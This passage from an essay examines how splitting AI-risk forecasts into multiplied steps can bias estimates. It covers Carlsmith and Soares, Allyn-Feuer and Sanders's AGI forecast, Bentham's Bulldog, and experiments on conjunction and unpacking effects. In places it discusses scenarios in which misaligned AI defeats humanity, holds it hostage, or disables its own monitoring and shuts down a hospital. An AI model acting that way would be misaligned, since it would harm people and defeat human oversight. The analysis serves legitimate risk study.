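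This fits the re-division test, which doesn't favour short lists over long ones. Someone who gave the shark prediction one overall probability of 10% would fail the test as soon as they considered the prediction's parts. It is harder to judge how conjunctive a less silly prediction is. Carlsmith mentions overly specific five-year forecasts of how a technology will develop, which can have the same weakness less obviously. He thinks finding the right divisions takes a kind of taste and offers no procedure for it.

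He does say that when steps share a cause, a good division should make that cause a premise. If Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that was, and how likely he was to win if it was true. The forecaster also has to add the chance that he would win without being one.

In the two-worlds example, the researchers can make "the industry is lax" their first premise. At step 4, they then don't have to infer from the first three steps whether the industry is lax, because they have already assumed it. The list now has six premises instead of five, yet the estimate is higher than the naive one. So adding the right premise can correct an estimate that was too low.

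Finding the right premise for AI risk is harder. Carlsmith suggested fast progress once AI reaches a certain level, the general incompetence of human institutions, and Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". But he sees little connection in the world between how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives and how well people respond to it. He thinks the most likely link is that one person's view of AI could be right about all three. He sketched a two-part argument: AGI arrives by 2070, and the researchers at Yudkowsky's institute who expect it to go badly are right.

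That is an honest way to expose a common cause, but it leaves most of the questions unanswered. To judge how likely Yudkowsky is to be right, a person still has to consider whether alignment is hard and whether institutions will cope, which are the questions in the longer list.

Carlsmith also objected to the suggestion that he had stretched the argument to get a low number. He thinks it needs at least two parts, because AI has to arrive and then people have to die as a result. He considered three close to the minimum: powerful AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and humanity fails to deal with it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, but he argued that survival is conjunctive here too. He thought Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument would make survival look too likely unless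 Carlsmith was very good at raising his later probabilities, and he saw no evidence that Carlsmith was.

### How much of the gap is about the facts

Carlsmith and Soares both answered the three-premise version, so for that comparison the number of steps is the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
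| The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 76.7% |

Replacing only Carlsmith's 20% with Soares's 95% raises the result from 4.6% to 21.6%. If we also use Soares's figure for how hard it is to build safe systems, the result rises to 58.7%. The rest of the difference comes from their estimates of how soon the systems will arrive.

The difference over the last premise comes from specific disagreements about the world. Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity probably won't get a warning on that scale, and he expects people would waste one if it came. His evidence is COVID-19, which he saw as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted governments wouldn't respond by ending research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example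 "fairly compelling", but he thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, the reaction would be extreme, with research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought events were unlikely to fall within such a narrow range.

Some of the gap could still come from the form of the argument. Reluctance to give high probabilities can't explain much of it, because that habit pushes answers towards the middle and so would have raised Carlsmith's 35% and 20%. Even three answers of 50% multiply to only 12.5%. Scenarios outside Carlsmith's premises can't explain the gap either if he is right that they carry less than half the risk, because including them would less than double his estimate.

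Poor conditioning is harder to rule out, and Carlsmith partly conceded it. He told Soares he had been thinking of raising his 40% probability that trillion-dollar damage would grow into a complete loss of human power, because the two might be more correlated than he had assumed. Doubling that figure to 80%, and leaving the other five premises alone, would raise his total to about 10%. If counting the missing routes doubled it again, the estimate would be about 20%. Even on these fairly generous assumptions, most of the gap to 77% remains, and it comes from different beliefs about AI and about how people would respond to it. Soares seems to have agreed, since he spent most of his comments on those beliefs and left the form of the argument until the end.

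When asked to explain the difference, Carlsmith said that he gives more weight than Soares to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions. He thinks alignment may be easier than Soares expects, progress may be slower, institutions may be more competent, or the whole way of thinking about AI may be confused. He therefore has substantial doubts about several premises where Soares is over 90% confident, "and this adds up". It should add up if the doubts are independent, since six independent doubts of 10% each leave a 53% chance that all six premises hold. But if all six doubts rest on one reason, so that the premises hold or fail together, that chance is 90%. Carlsmith's doubts about alignment and about institutions look fairly separate. His doubt about the whole way of thinking is much more like a single shared reason, so he should count it only once.

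## Long chains by authors who knew the objection

Carlsmith knew that a list of steps could bias his estimate, and he wasn't sure he had corrected for it. Other authors who know about the bias may be no better at correcting for it. Two forecasts help to examine this because their authors knew the objection, explained why they thought it didn't apply to them, and discussed it with their critics.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

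In 2023, Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith had written his report, held an essay contest that asked, among other things, how likely AGI was by 2043. The organisers defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks for roughly what a human worker costs, or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the probability at 0.4%.

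They call AI that meets this definition "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 an hour. An AI as intelligent as a person wouldn't count if it were too expensive to replace most workers. Both authors expected stunning progress in AI within twenty years, and Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions.

| Step, given the steps above it | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
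| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI doesn't delay its own progress, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
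| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had an 80% chance, the combined probability would be only 10.7%.

They name the two standard errors, citing Silver's Trump forecast as an example of one, and say they made neither. They argue that they haven't overlooked other routes because their steps are general enough to cover any algorithm or design. Their one opinionated assumption is that an AGI built by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips. On conditioning, they say that some of their figures are quite different from their unconditional estimates. For example, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI builds chip factories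 and power stations much faster than ours does, but also has a greater risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, because AGI would alarm governments and biotechnology would be easier to misuse.

The cost step lowers the final estimate more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that matching it with a computer would cost about $1 million an hour. That cost would have to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000, and they expected better hardware to reduce it by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. The rest would have to come from an AGI needing far less computation than a brain, which they thought possible but very uncertain. If all the other steps were certain, the total would still be only 16%. As with Kaufman's doubts about frozen brains, much of the pessimism comes from one empirical claim,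 which readers can dispute without rejecting the list of steps.

One critic objected that, on this measure, matching the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by a factor of 10 or even 100, which he thought would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. Adding the full 20 points would raise that step from 16% to 36% and the total to 0.9%, still below the 1% in the paper's title.

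### Steps that might not be necessary

Critics thought that several of the ten steps were unnecessary. The second step assumes that AI would learn skilled jobs as people do, through 20 to 30 years of practice in which each attempt builds on the last. An AI that learned this way couldn't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human cook, so it would finish its training too late. The critics answered that thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once and pool what they learn, and that developers already trained AI this way. Sanders replied that this might not work for every job, especially where feedback from the real world is slow or expensive. That matters because AI that could learn only some jobs quickly wouldn't meet the contest's definition. But his reply only supports a probability below 100%, and is as consistent with 90% as with 40%.

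Another complaint was that good luck on one step can make up for bad luck on another. Suppose someone wants to know whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. Each quantity has an even chance of being above its own average, so multiplying gives 1 in 32. The right answer is about 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another. Sanders objected that the paper used conditional probabilities, but these don't solve the problem. If the quantities are independent, every conditional probability is still 50%, and multiplying them gives the probability that all five are above average, not the probability that their sum is.

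Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of these trade-offs. Their 16% estimate combines the amount of computation an AGI needs with the price of computation, so an efficient program can make up for expensive chips. Their 46% estimate for chip production covers a range of possible needs. They are less flexible about robots, though a sufficiently capable AI might manage with clumsier bodies.

The critics also found that several steps rely on the same evidence. The paper treats the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that AI lacks some fundamental algorithm. But it also says that learning from real driving is slow, and that computers are far less powerful than brains. Any one of these could explain the delay. If computing power was the whole problem, for example, the delay is not evidence of a missing algorithm. Lowering three probabilities because of this delay counts the same evidence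 three times.

### Events that speed AI up

The largest disagreement was over whether AI would speed up its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this unlikely to happen early enough to matter. They expected the first AGIs to be expensive and unreliable, and companies to take years to learn how to use them. They also noted that steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuelled steam engines, but British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. And the world already has millions of clever people whom nobody pays to do AI research, which suggests to them that a lack of money limits the research more than a lack of clever people.

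Their critics replied that AI would only have to do research, not every job, to accelerate progress. It could then help improve algorithms, robots and chip production together, so faster research would be a common cause of the first five steps. Sanders agreed that this was probably the main point in dispute, and that someone who expected faster self-improvement would find the paper's probabilities too low and too independent.

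One critic noticed that the list includes five kinds of event that could derail AI progress but none that could speed it up. The critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, an economic boom that increases funding for AI, and an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 14.3%, which raises the overall probability of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to about 14.5%. If each has only a 1% chance, the overall probability is still 3.3%.

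The authors replied that they hadn't explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and led to much higher numbers. This is a substantial concession, because they had denied overlooking routes. The 5% figures are invented, and the critic accepted that it may be harder to rescue a world that is decades behind than to delay one that is barely on schedule. But when a chain's probability is as low as 0.4%, adding a neglected route with a 1% probability will more than triple the total.

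### Derailments and the deadline

The same critic raised a problem of timing. On the authors' figures, the first five steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043. If they do happen, they probably finish just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Yet the last five steps together imply a 62% chance of derailment.

The authors answered that the derailments don't have to come last. The first five steps describe what would happen if nothing went badly wrong, and the last five give the chance that something interrupts progress that was otherwise on track. A pandemic in 2025 could therefore count as a derailment. The critic pointed out that the paper often justifies the risk of derailment by assuming that AGI already exists, as when Russia lashes out because the United States has invented it. The authors said that AGI would probably appear well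 before cheap, transformative AGI, so it could provoke a war in the meantime.

That answer is coherent, but it makes the conditions hard to keep track of, and the authors admitted one likely mistake. Much of their war risk comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But by that point in the list, chip production is supposed to have grown massively, so the world might depend much less on Taiwan. The authors called this "a great criticism" and said they might have been thinking too much of today's factories. The paper thus contains an example of the error it warns against, although correcting it would change little, since the total would be 1.1% even with no risk of derailment.

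### The ten steps in late 2026

Progress since 2023 favours the critics on the software steps. AI systems now prove famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They didn't need decades of practice, so the second step no longer looks like much of an obstacle for work done on a computer. More than a billion people use AI, which would be impossible if useful mental work cost anything like $1 million an hour. There are also signs that progress is accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

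But the definition requires AI to be able to do nearly all valuable tasks. The research group Epoch AI reported in the same month that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. A computer can also check a mathematical proof quickly and cheaply, an advantage that many jobs lack. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to improve fastest in areas like this, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about nursing or plumbing. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November 2026 that data centre construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, which makes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's worry about investors' willingness to pay for chips and power look less serious. Software progress is weaker evidence about robots, and hardly any evidence about pandemics.

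If a reader raises the first three steps to 95%, 90% and 80% and leaves the rest unchanged, the total becomes 7.1%, about eighteen times the original. The reader should probably change the others too, since AI that good would also help to design robots and chip factories.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the five stages

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a shorter chain in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He lists five things that might prevent this and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

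| What prevents the disaster | Chance that it does | Risk still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He doesn't find 2.6% reassuring. He calls a risk of that size insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

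Bentham's Bulldog said he didn't think he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages. In Silver's case, he argued, a candidate who gets through the first few stages will very likely get through the others, whereas a misaligned AI doesn't guarantee that everyone dies. He also noted that five stages can lower a probability without any fallacy, since if things go wrong with 80% probability at each stage, the chance that they go wrong at all five is about one in three.

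Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it. He was particularly annoyed by a remark about the "outside view", which means judging a case by how such things usually turn out instead of by its details. Bentham's Bulldog knew that several people he respects put the risk at 10% or more. He answered that taking an outside view of each step still leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them, which leads to a figure near his own.

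Harms gives an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose someone divides the next hundred years into single years and asks how likely humanity is to survive superintelligence in each, given that it has survived so far. For a year like 2093, 99% might feel like a reasonable outside view. But

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so a hundred such answers imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. To express a total risk of 2.6% in this format, a person would have to answer about 99.97% for every year, and few people have any feel for the difference between 99% and 99.97%.

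The example is a stronger objection to the remark than to the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog gave separate reasons for each of his five numbers, which range from 10% to 70%, so he doesn't seem to have filled in a default. An outside view would be more useful if he applied it once, to the final answer. The people he respects have already estimated the whole risk, and their figures are evidence about it however anyone divides the path. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog should, by his own standards, be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at about 10%.

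A more damaging criticism concerns the second and third stages, which are both about whether people can align AI. Harms asks why these are separate, and suggests merging them into one stage with a 91% chance of success. That leaves the total unchanged, because the chance of failure is still 9%. But someone asked directly how likely alignment is to succeed might well say 70%, and the total would then be 8.6%.

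The third stage also reuses arguments from the second. It assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism there include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. Harms first took the second stage to cover only training on human feedback, but after a commenter objected, he accepted that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant current methods in general. This broader reading weakens some of Harms's case against the 70% at the second stage, but it makes the double counting worse. If the second stage already covers everything developers do now, Bentham's Bulldog can count only methods they don't yet use in the third.

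The fourth stage has hidden requirements too. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms lists five: the AI has to do something scary, people have to notice, they have to band together to stop it, they have to win, and then they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, these multiply to 33%, compared with the 60% Bentham's Bulldog gives. One commenter objected that the argument for doom is conjunctive, so the argument against it must be disjunctive. That is true across the five stages, but avoiding doom at any one stage can still require several things to happen. The weak point in the list is the permanent ban, because a temporary one would be enough if researchers used the time to solve alignment.

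Harms also names routes that the five stages leave out. People could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage even if most AIs were aligned, or people could gradually lose control as they compete to keep up. Bentham's Bulldog did account for misuse. He gave disasters of other kinds a separate probability of about 8%, three times the 2.6% for his chain. An official who heard only the 2.6% would miss most of the risk that Bentham's Bulldog sees.

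### Two dozen things that must go right

Pessimists can make the same mistake, as Soares recognised when he listed his requirements for survival. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an imaginary conversation between Doomimir, who expects AI to destroy humanity, and Simplicia, who isn't so sure. Doomimir distinguishes the period when AI is weaker than people and they can still correct its faults from the period when it is stronger and they can't. Doomimir says that if two dozen things change between these periods, developers might prepare for three quarters of them, but some of their solutions would fail on the first try and other problems would surprise them.

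Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 things has a 95% chance of going right, and they are independent, the chance that they all do is

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29.

If the true chance of success is 90%, each of the 24 steps would need a probability of about 99.6% (0.9^(1/24) ≈ 0.9956). Someone who assigns lower probabilities because 99.6% sounds arrogant will end up far too pessimistic.

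Simplicia takes the need for such an extreme figure as a clue that the things aren't independent. The clue is unreliable, because any chain of 24 steps needs conditional probabilities of about that size to reach 90%. It matters much more whether the 95% is already conditional on the earlier steps having gone well.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI's good behaviour carries over to new situations in general, in which case it copes with all 24 changes. Otherwise it copes with each change half the time. Any one change, taken alone, then has a 95% chance of going well:

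0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

But the chance that all 24 go well is 90%, not 29%.

Simplicia thinks something similar happened with image generators. A sceptic could once have argued that such a program must learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go well together, and that nobody could get all of these right at once. Image generators exist anyway, because they learn these things in much the same way. One reader replied that the first ones were terrible, and that developers could improve them slowly because a bad picture does no great harm. The analogy is therefore good evidence that successes can share a cause, but poor evidence that they come on the first try, which is what Doomimir cares about.

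Another commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out that it matters how developers got past the earlier problems. If a team prevented all of them, there is some reason to expect that it will prevent the next one, but there is less reason if it repaired each problem after noticing it, even if its products now work perfectly. A team that relied on repairs hasn't shown that it can prevent problems, which it will need to do when repairs are no longer possible.

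Doomimir calls Simplicia's question stupid and doesn't answer it. A proper answer would explain why the 24 changes threaten the AI's behaviour in different ways. If they are separate dangers, each with a 5% chance of disaster, then the 29% chance of avoiding disaster is correct and the pessimism is justified.

### Telling a fair chain from a misleading one

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that their framework isn't a trick. The estimate does show that the framework allows a high answer, and that they are willing to go as high as 99% on a step. But a chain can pass this check and still leave out routes to AGI, because the same routes are missing from the estimates for both 2043 and 2100. A reader can look for missing routes by asking, for each event that could stop the chain, whether a similar event could restart it. A war might destroy chip factories,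 or it might start a race to build AGI.

They also listed whole futures instead of steps, twenty in which transformative AGI fails to arrive by 2043 and two in which it arrives. This would suggest a starting probability of 2/22, or 9%. They admit that someone who described two failures and twenty successes could argue just as well for 91%. Counting scenarios therefore can't be used to check an estimate based on steps.

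The re-division test is more revealing. Bentham's Bulldog passes it on alignment only if he would have given 91% to the second and third stages combined. A forecaster can also list the evidence for each number and check which of it still applies once the earlier steps are assumed. Bentham's Bulldog would need reasons for his third stage that still hold if ordinary training has failed, and Doomimir would need a reason for each of the 24 dangers.

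Finally, a chain has to end in the event that matters for the decision. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conclude that the fundamental problems of AI safety won't become pressing within twenty years. But they also say that an AI designing a weapon to wipe out humanity would need to do it only once, so the cost would be irrelevant. That danger doesn't require AI to meet the $25 limit, or a large supply of cheap robots. So even if the 0.4% were exactly right, it wouldn't be an upper limit on the risk.

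## How people judge a risk shown whole or in parts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that a long list of steps could bias their estimate, but an official who reads such a list may not, and has to judge the risk from whatever description the researchers chose. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how describing the same event differently changes people's answers. One of their best-known findings is that adding a step to a story can make people think it more likely, which looks like the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy.

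### Stories judged as a whole

Suppose someone can bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The seven draws may feel safer because each is likely to be red, but the probability of getting all seven is 0.9⁷, or 47.8%. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) gave people similar choices between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series. People tended to judge the probability of the series as closer to the probability of its individual events than it was.

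People overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If 10% of the marbles in a bag are red and each marble is put back after it is drawn, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries is 52.2%, but a bet on this looks poor because each draw will probably fail.

The conjunction fallacy is a more blatant error, because people who commit it rate a combination of events above one of its own parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students in April 1982 about possible events in 1983. Half of them estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the longer description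 also fits the shorter one, yet the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood and 2.2% for the flood alone. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations at 0.47%. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a smaller effect, raising the average estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%.

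The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman also suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The higher conditional probability then raises their estimate of the two together. An official who hears that an AI system might disable its monitoring and then shut down a hospital could make the same mistake by thinking mainly about how likely the shutdown is once the monitoring is off.

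The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version of the question, so they had no reason to misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Some people might have made that kind of mistake in the most famous example, where Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but some of them might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist.

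Tversky and Kahneman also tested this explanation on doctors. They asked 103 of them to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they hadn't assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

Training in statistics helped when the comparison was easy to see. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements. But training made no difference when people saw only one of the two, and an official normally sees only one version of a briefing.

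Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make them in ordinary life. The extra detail also has to fit the story for people to make the error. They did not make it with "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", because the two parts conflict.

### What people miss in a list

A list of alternatives can mislead people by leaving some out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published two years earlier in *Fault trees*. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, and asked what share of the failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing.

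A student who noticed that part of the tree was missing should have moved that part's share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues used the answers of people who saw the full tree to calculate how large that category should have been. They later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people answered |
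|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did somewhat better than the students, though Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. But only 29 mechanics took part across the two versions, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

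In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. This matters more for AI risk than the shares do, because the official wants to know how likely the harm is, not just which route will cause it. Readers will probably also give too little weight to branches marked "other", like those in Barrett and Baum's tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the low figures. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure what the labels cover (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The last would be a fairly reasonable mistake for an official, since the researchers are supposed to know the main routes.

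In *Fault trees*, people thought a group of causes was more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. So a report that lists "theft by criminals" and "theft by a foreign state" separately may make theft seem a bigger part of the problem than one that lists "theft" once.

### Unpacking an event

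Tversky and Koehler tried to explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A. Unpacking a description usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more prominent. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", for example, though the two mean the same.

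Listing the ways an outcome could happen could change people's judgement of AI risk without telling them how likely any of those ways is. Suppose "AI causes severe damage" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 4, so the judged risk is 1/5, or 20%. If a list of routes to severe damage doubles the support for damage, the judged risk rises to 2/6, or 33%. If a list of ways people might prevent the damage doubles the support for safety instead, the judged risk falls to 1/9, or 11%. Yudkowsky complained about this manipulation in the cryonics dispute, and it works equally well in both directions.

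Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested a further consequence. They told 115 people at Stanford University that certain students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. The participants then judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but for 108 of the 115 participants they added up to more.

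Support theory's explanation is that people give too little weight to the majors they lump together as "not economics". If all four majors have equal support and people give the other three only half the weight they deserve, each major gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four probabilities add up to 160%.

The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students, such as statistics, than when it was something like modern physics. Evidence that suited all the majors made people rate each one as more likely, though only one could be true. Similarly, if people had to guess what will cause the first severe AI disaster, a frightening incident might make theft, accidents and deliberate misuse all seem more likely.

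One objection is that people take the list as a hint. If an experimenter mentions cancer, they may infer that cancer is important. Tversky and Koehler avoided this problem by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. Nobody could think the experimenter had picked the number for a reason, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

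Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Tversky and Koehler found it among doctors. Fox and Birke's *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (2002) found that lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes of injury, custody and antitrust cases when those outcomes were described in more detail.

Later experiments showed that unpacking can also lower a judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing atypical ones made the event seem less likely. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease. The atypical examples may lead people to think of a narrower category. Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking* in which more detail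 often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

Separate judgements can also add up to too little, under conditions that Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. If one group judges how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and another judges the reverse, their average answers add up to less than 100%. People who know little about either liquid find little support for whichever claim they are asked about.

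Listing routes to an AI disaster may make it seem more likely to an official if the list reminds them of ordinary routes they had forgotten, such as careless deployment. But if the list starts with nanotechnology and other exotic weapons, the official may find AI disasters in general harder to believe. Few people know much about how AI systems fail, which might lower their estimates of the risk further.

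### How both errors can be real

In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that adding details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and he suggests counting the details in a favourite futurist's predictions. He later complained that Silver had made the opposite error, adding stages that made an event look too improbable.

The two warnings are compatible because they concern different tasks. The forecasters in Istanbul read a story and gave one probability for all of it, while Silver gave a probability for each stage and multiplied them.

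The same person could make both mistakes about the same chain. Suppose five steps each have a true conditional probability of 85%, so the chain has a probability of 44%. Someone who reads it as a story may say 60%, because each event seems to follow naturally from the last. If the researchers then ask for a separate figure for each step, the same person may think 85% is too confident and say 70% every time, which gives a product of 17%.

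Tversky and Kahneman summarise several experiments from before 1983 in which people generally gave a conjunction a higher probability than they should have, given their own estimates for its parts. Similarly, in both AI surveys (Bates's and the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's six questions), the direct estimate was higher than the product of the steps, though combining different people's answers can produce some of that gap.

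When a person's direct estimate of a risk differs from the product of the probabilities they give its steps, the gap doesn't show which figure is wrong. In Bar-Hillel's gambles, anyone who knows what the bag contains can calculate the correct probability and check both figures against it. Nobody can do this for AI risk. If a person's direct estimate is 5% and their steps multiply to 1%, a persuasive story may have made the direct estimate too high, or they may have given the steps probabilities that were too low.

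The experimental evidence that people overrate a coherent story is much stronger than the evidence that they underrate its steps. Some indirect evidence for the second claim comes from a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, after learning that car accidents kill 50,000. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They put deaths from botulism at 183, when the true number was 2, and deaths from heart disease at about 24,000, when the true number was 738,000. If people pull the probabilities of steps towards the middle in the same way, their estimates for the likely steps will be too low, and so will the product.

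But the same habit makes the product too high when the steps are unlikely. Five steps with a true probability of 10% each multiply to 0.001%. Someone who finds 10% too extreme and says 30% for each will get 0.24%, which is 243 times too high. Middling answers therefore understate the risk only if most of the steps are likely, and the two sides often disagree about whether they are.

People are also more willing to give extreme probabilities than Yudkowsky suggests, at least on factual questions. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half their answers. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability reduced this overconfidence somewhat, but people still gave odds of at least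 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and were right on 83% of those. Someone this overconfident could easily give 99% to a step that should get 73%. But people may be more cautious about future events, or when they know an audience will see their numbers.

These experiments don't clearly support Yudkowsky's point about conditioning either. He thinks that when people imagine the early steps have happened, they don't raise the probabilities of the later steps enough. But Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for the conjunction fallacy relies on causal links strongly influencing people. In one of their studies, 55 students estimated what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack. The average answer was 59%, which is surely far too high. The students knew that age and heart attacks go together, and seem to have overrated the connection.

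Both could be true of different steps. "The system disables its monitoring" leads so naturally to "nobody stops it in time" that people might put the conditional probability too high. "The behaviour also occurs outside tests" has no such obvious link to that outcome, but the two may share a cause, such as a careless industry. People are more likely to miss a shared cause because it doesn't make a good story.

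Of the three errors Yudkowsky describes, overlooking alternatives is the best supported. In the fault-tree studies, people failed to notice missing routes even when the tree included a place to put them, which a harm chain usually lacks.

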